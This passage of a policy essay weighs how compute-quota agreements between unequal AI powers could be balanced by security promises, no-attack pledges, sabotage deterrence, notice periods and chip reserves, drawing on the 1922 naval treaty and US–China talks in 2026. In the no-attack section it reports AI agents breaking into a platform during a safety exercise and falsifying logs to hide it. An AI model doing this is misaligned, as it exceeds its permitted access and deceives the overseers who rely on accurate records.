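A state can put some distance between itself and a rival by disconnecting important systems from outside networks, though it then loses remote access to them. The rival could help by promising not to hide dormant software in the smaller state's power grid or ports in peacetime. But such software is easy to conceal, unlike a dry dock at Guam, so the smaller state would have little reason to relax its defences.

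Distance still matters when AI controls physical weapons. Drones and uncrewed boats run out of fuel, and jamming can cut them off from a distant data centre, so they may need to carry their own chips or use computers nearby. The closest equivalent to Article XIX would be an agreement by the larger state to keep such weapons and their bases away from the smaller state's coast, which would give the smaller state a local advantage. Satellites could find runways, hangars and large launchers, but they could not find the software that lets a drone choose its own targets, and the drone's owner could install it later.

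For China, the weaker state, the area in question would include Taiwan. According to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026), Xi Jinping wants the United States to permanently stop selling arms to Taiwan and to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips. A promise on arms sales would be fairly easy to check and would give China an advantage where it most wants one. It could therefore meet China's security concerns better than almost any promise about AI itself.

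The trade would also be very risky. Taiwan would bear most of the burden and might have no say, just as the people of the Philippines had none over the American bases in 1922. To get China to accept a limit on computing, the United States would also be weakening the protection of the Taiwanese factories that make almost all advanced processors. If China later took control of those factories, it would have much less reason to respect the limit.

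So restraint could give the smaller holder a local advantage only where AI depends on ships, aircraft or other equipment that has to be nearby. It could not do so in cyberattack, scientific research or intelligence analysis.

### The India–Pakistan model

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, aimed at destroying or damaging each other's nuclear facilities. The agreement covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. Every year on 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites.

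The agreement came into force in 1991, and the two governments first exchanged lists in January 1992. They have done so every year since, including in January 2026, despite fighting in Kashmir in 1999 and trading air and missile strikes in May 2025. After the 2025 fighting, India denied reports that it had struck a site in Pakistan linked to nuclear weapons.

Neither country can inspect the other's sites. In 1992 each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its list, and the agreement survived. An attack on a listed site would be hard to hide, so the pledge does not depend much on inspection.

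Two states with AI data centres could make a similar agreement. They would have to decide whether it covered the supporting power stations, cooling plants and cables, and whether damage included corrupted data as well as broken machines. Each could use satellites to check part of the other's list. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and a government might leave its most sensitive sites off its list.

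A pledge not to attack data centres would be weaker than one covering reactors. A bombed reactor could spread radiation across the border, so India and Pakistan each have a selfish reason to keep their promise. Bombing a data centre poses no such danger to the attacker. If the data centre is also used to direct drones or analyse intelligence, a general will see it as an ordinary military target.

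Covert sabotage is a further problem, since a failed transformer or a software fault may be an accident, a crime or an attack by another state. AI agents have made the cause harder to judge, because they can break into computers without an order from any government. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the target had been a Chinese data centre, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government. A no-attack pledge for AI would therefore need a quick way to report accidents, and probably a duty to help investigate them.

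### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival gain decisive superiority through AI. It would first spy on the rival's project, then sabotage it covertly, and if necessary launch open cyberattacks or bomb its data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends making it more stable by setting clear rules of escalation, being more open about data centres, and building them far from cities.

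A state with less compute already has some protection if it can put its rival's data centres out of action, because it then does not need to match them. For such a state, a pledge not to attack data centres would take away its best means of restraining its rival, so it might want a higher quota in return for signing.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but here a state would have to strike first, possibly against a nuclear-armed country, because of what a computer program might later become. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubted that governments could tell how close a rival was to a dangerous system, or that sabotage would do more than delay it. David Abecassis,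 one of Scher's co-authors, wanted clearer red lines, set early enough for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information.

Their reply is somewhat persuasive, since a government may hold back even if it thinks sabotage is only fairly likely. The objection about delay is harder to answer. If a state can replace a data centre in four months and has kept copies of its models elsewhere, destroying the building would delay it by about four months. For a longer delay, its rival would have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time.

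The smaller state's threat of sabotage may also fade as the gap in compute grows, because the larger state could use its extra computing power to find flaws in its own software and watch for intruders. To preserve the threat, the larger state could promise to keep its biggest data centres in known places and above ground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that each side stayed open to retaliation. But a government would find it very hard to tell its citizens that it had left expensive infrastructure exposed on purpose.

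### A promise to defend

The United States could promise to defend a country that accepted a small compute quota. It already promises to defend allies such as Japan and the NATO members. NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, and the United States and Japan reached a similar understanding about their treaty in 2019. These allies would gain little new protection, so the American offer might amount to a threat to withdraw the protection they already had.

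An ally also has less reason than a rival to object to an unequal quota. If the United States would use its extra computing power to defend South Korea, a larger American quota makes South Korea safer, though it makes American rivals less safe. Defence promises therefore work best for allies, which need the least compensation.

Countries outside the American alliances could gain more. In autumn 2025, President Trump declared by executive order that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. A president can make such a promise without a Senate vote, and a later president can cancel it without one. A state that had given up chips in exchange for the promise would want a treaty, or at least the right to buy the chips if the promise lapsed.

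No country could credibly promise to defend China against the United States. The United States could promise only not to attack, and Ukraine's experience with the Budapest Memorandum shows how little such a promise may protect a country that has disarmed. The 1922 settlement did not commit anyone to defend Japan either, since the Four-Power Treaty required only consultation.

### The American–Chinese talks of autumn 2026

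Neither the United States nor China has announced any negotiation over compute quotas. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House expected the two sides to meet for the talks by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to official statements, the purpose of the talks is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). On the day Xi's visit began, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

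Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out somewhat larger aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. The incident channel would let each government warn the other directly.

Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The United States was therefore restricting hosted compute, which could serve as compensation in a bargain over compute, in the same week that it was discussing safety.

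Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), said they would draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Its Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Xi called for better coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

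Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. In the same interview, which The Straits Times covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China.

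That understanding is a far weaker form of restraint than Article XIX. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have not defined a major operation, or said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding does go further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz).

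The understanding would not compensate China for having less compute, even if both governments kept to it. It applies equally to both countries, and the United States could still use its greater compute to advise commanders, find targets and design weapons.

The incident channel could be more useful, because a no-attack pledge would need one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

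Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept a permanently smaller quota, whatever security promises come with it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

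### Short notice and fast construction

Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, compared with two years under the naval treaty, and would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a large training run and started to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months. Four months' notice would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86.

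This notice period protects members against an outsider, but it does much less to protect a member with a small quota against one with a large quota. The member with the large quota would already have the chips and buildings, so it could exceed a limit on training or military use without constructing anything. Four months' warning would help the member with the small quota only if the other waited for the notice to expire.

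Fast construction also makes accepting a smaller compute quota easier to reverse. Japan could not quickly replace a scrapped battleship, but a state with a small quota might add a large data centre within a year. In principle, that makes the smaller quota less dangerous to accept, although a rival might control the supply of chips the state would need.

A right to leave the agreement helps a state that can build compute quickly, but may harm one that cannot. Suppose two states have 100 and 60 units of compute when an agreement ends. If the larger one adds 10 units a month and the smaller adds 3, they have 220 and 96 after a year. The smaller state then has 44 per cent as much compute as the larger, down from 60 per cent. To stay at 60 per cent, it would have to add 6 units a month.

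Under Hughes's plan of December 1921, a power that wanted to fortify its islands would have to announce it, and the other could then end the naval agreement. The plan had the same weakness for Japan, but it contains a useful idea for AI. A state with a large quota could promise to give notice before it exceeded a ceiling on military computing or built an unlisted data centre. The state with the smaller quota could then leave the agreement or raise its quota by a fixed amount. The state with the large quota would remain free to act, which might make the promise easier for its legislature to accept.

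The two governments would need to choose events that both could recognise. A public announcement, as in Hughes's plan, is hard to dispute. For AI, suitable events would include the expulsion of inspectors, a halt to promised chip deliveries, or the construction of an undeclared site large enough for satellites to find. A suspected cyberattack would be a poor choice, because the accused state could deny it and the accuser might have invented it to escape its quota.

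They would also need to write the link between the quota and the security promise into the treaty itself. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw because of changed circumstances only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. A state that had received its security promise in a separate speech or communiqué could find this hard to prove. The reservation Tokyo wanted in 1921 would have served this purpose.

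A stock of spare chips would make the right to leave more valuable. Scher and colleagues' draft allows chips to remain switched off while inspectors continuously confirm that nobody is using them. The smaller state could keep such chips on its own territory, outside its quota, and turn them on if the larger state broke a linked promise. In the example above, turning on a reserve of 10 units would immediately raise the smaller state's share from 60 to 70 per cent. This would keep its share above 60 per cent for a little over three months while it built more. To stay above 60 per cent for a year, it would need a reserve of 36 units.

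The larger state would worry that its rival might invent a reason to switch the chips on. It could ask for a reserve of its own, but that would cancel much of the benefit. Both states could instead hold keys to each other's chips, so that each could stop the other's AI development if the other broke the agreement. Finke mentions this arrangement but does not assume it will exist. Such keys would make the smaller state's threat credible without any construction. But they would also let each state shut down the other's data centres in a war, so neither military would be likely to allow them on the computers it depended on most.
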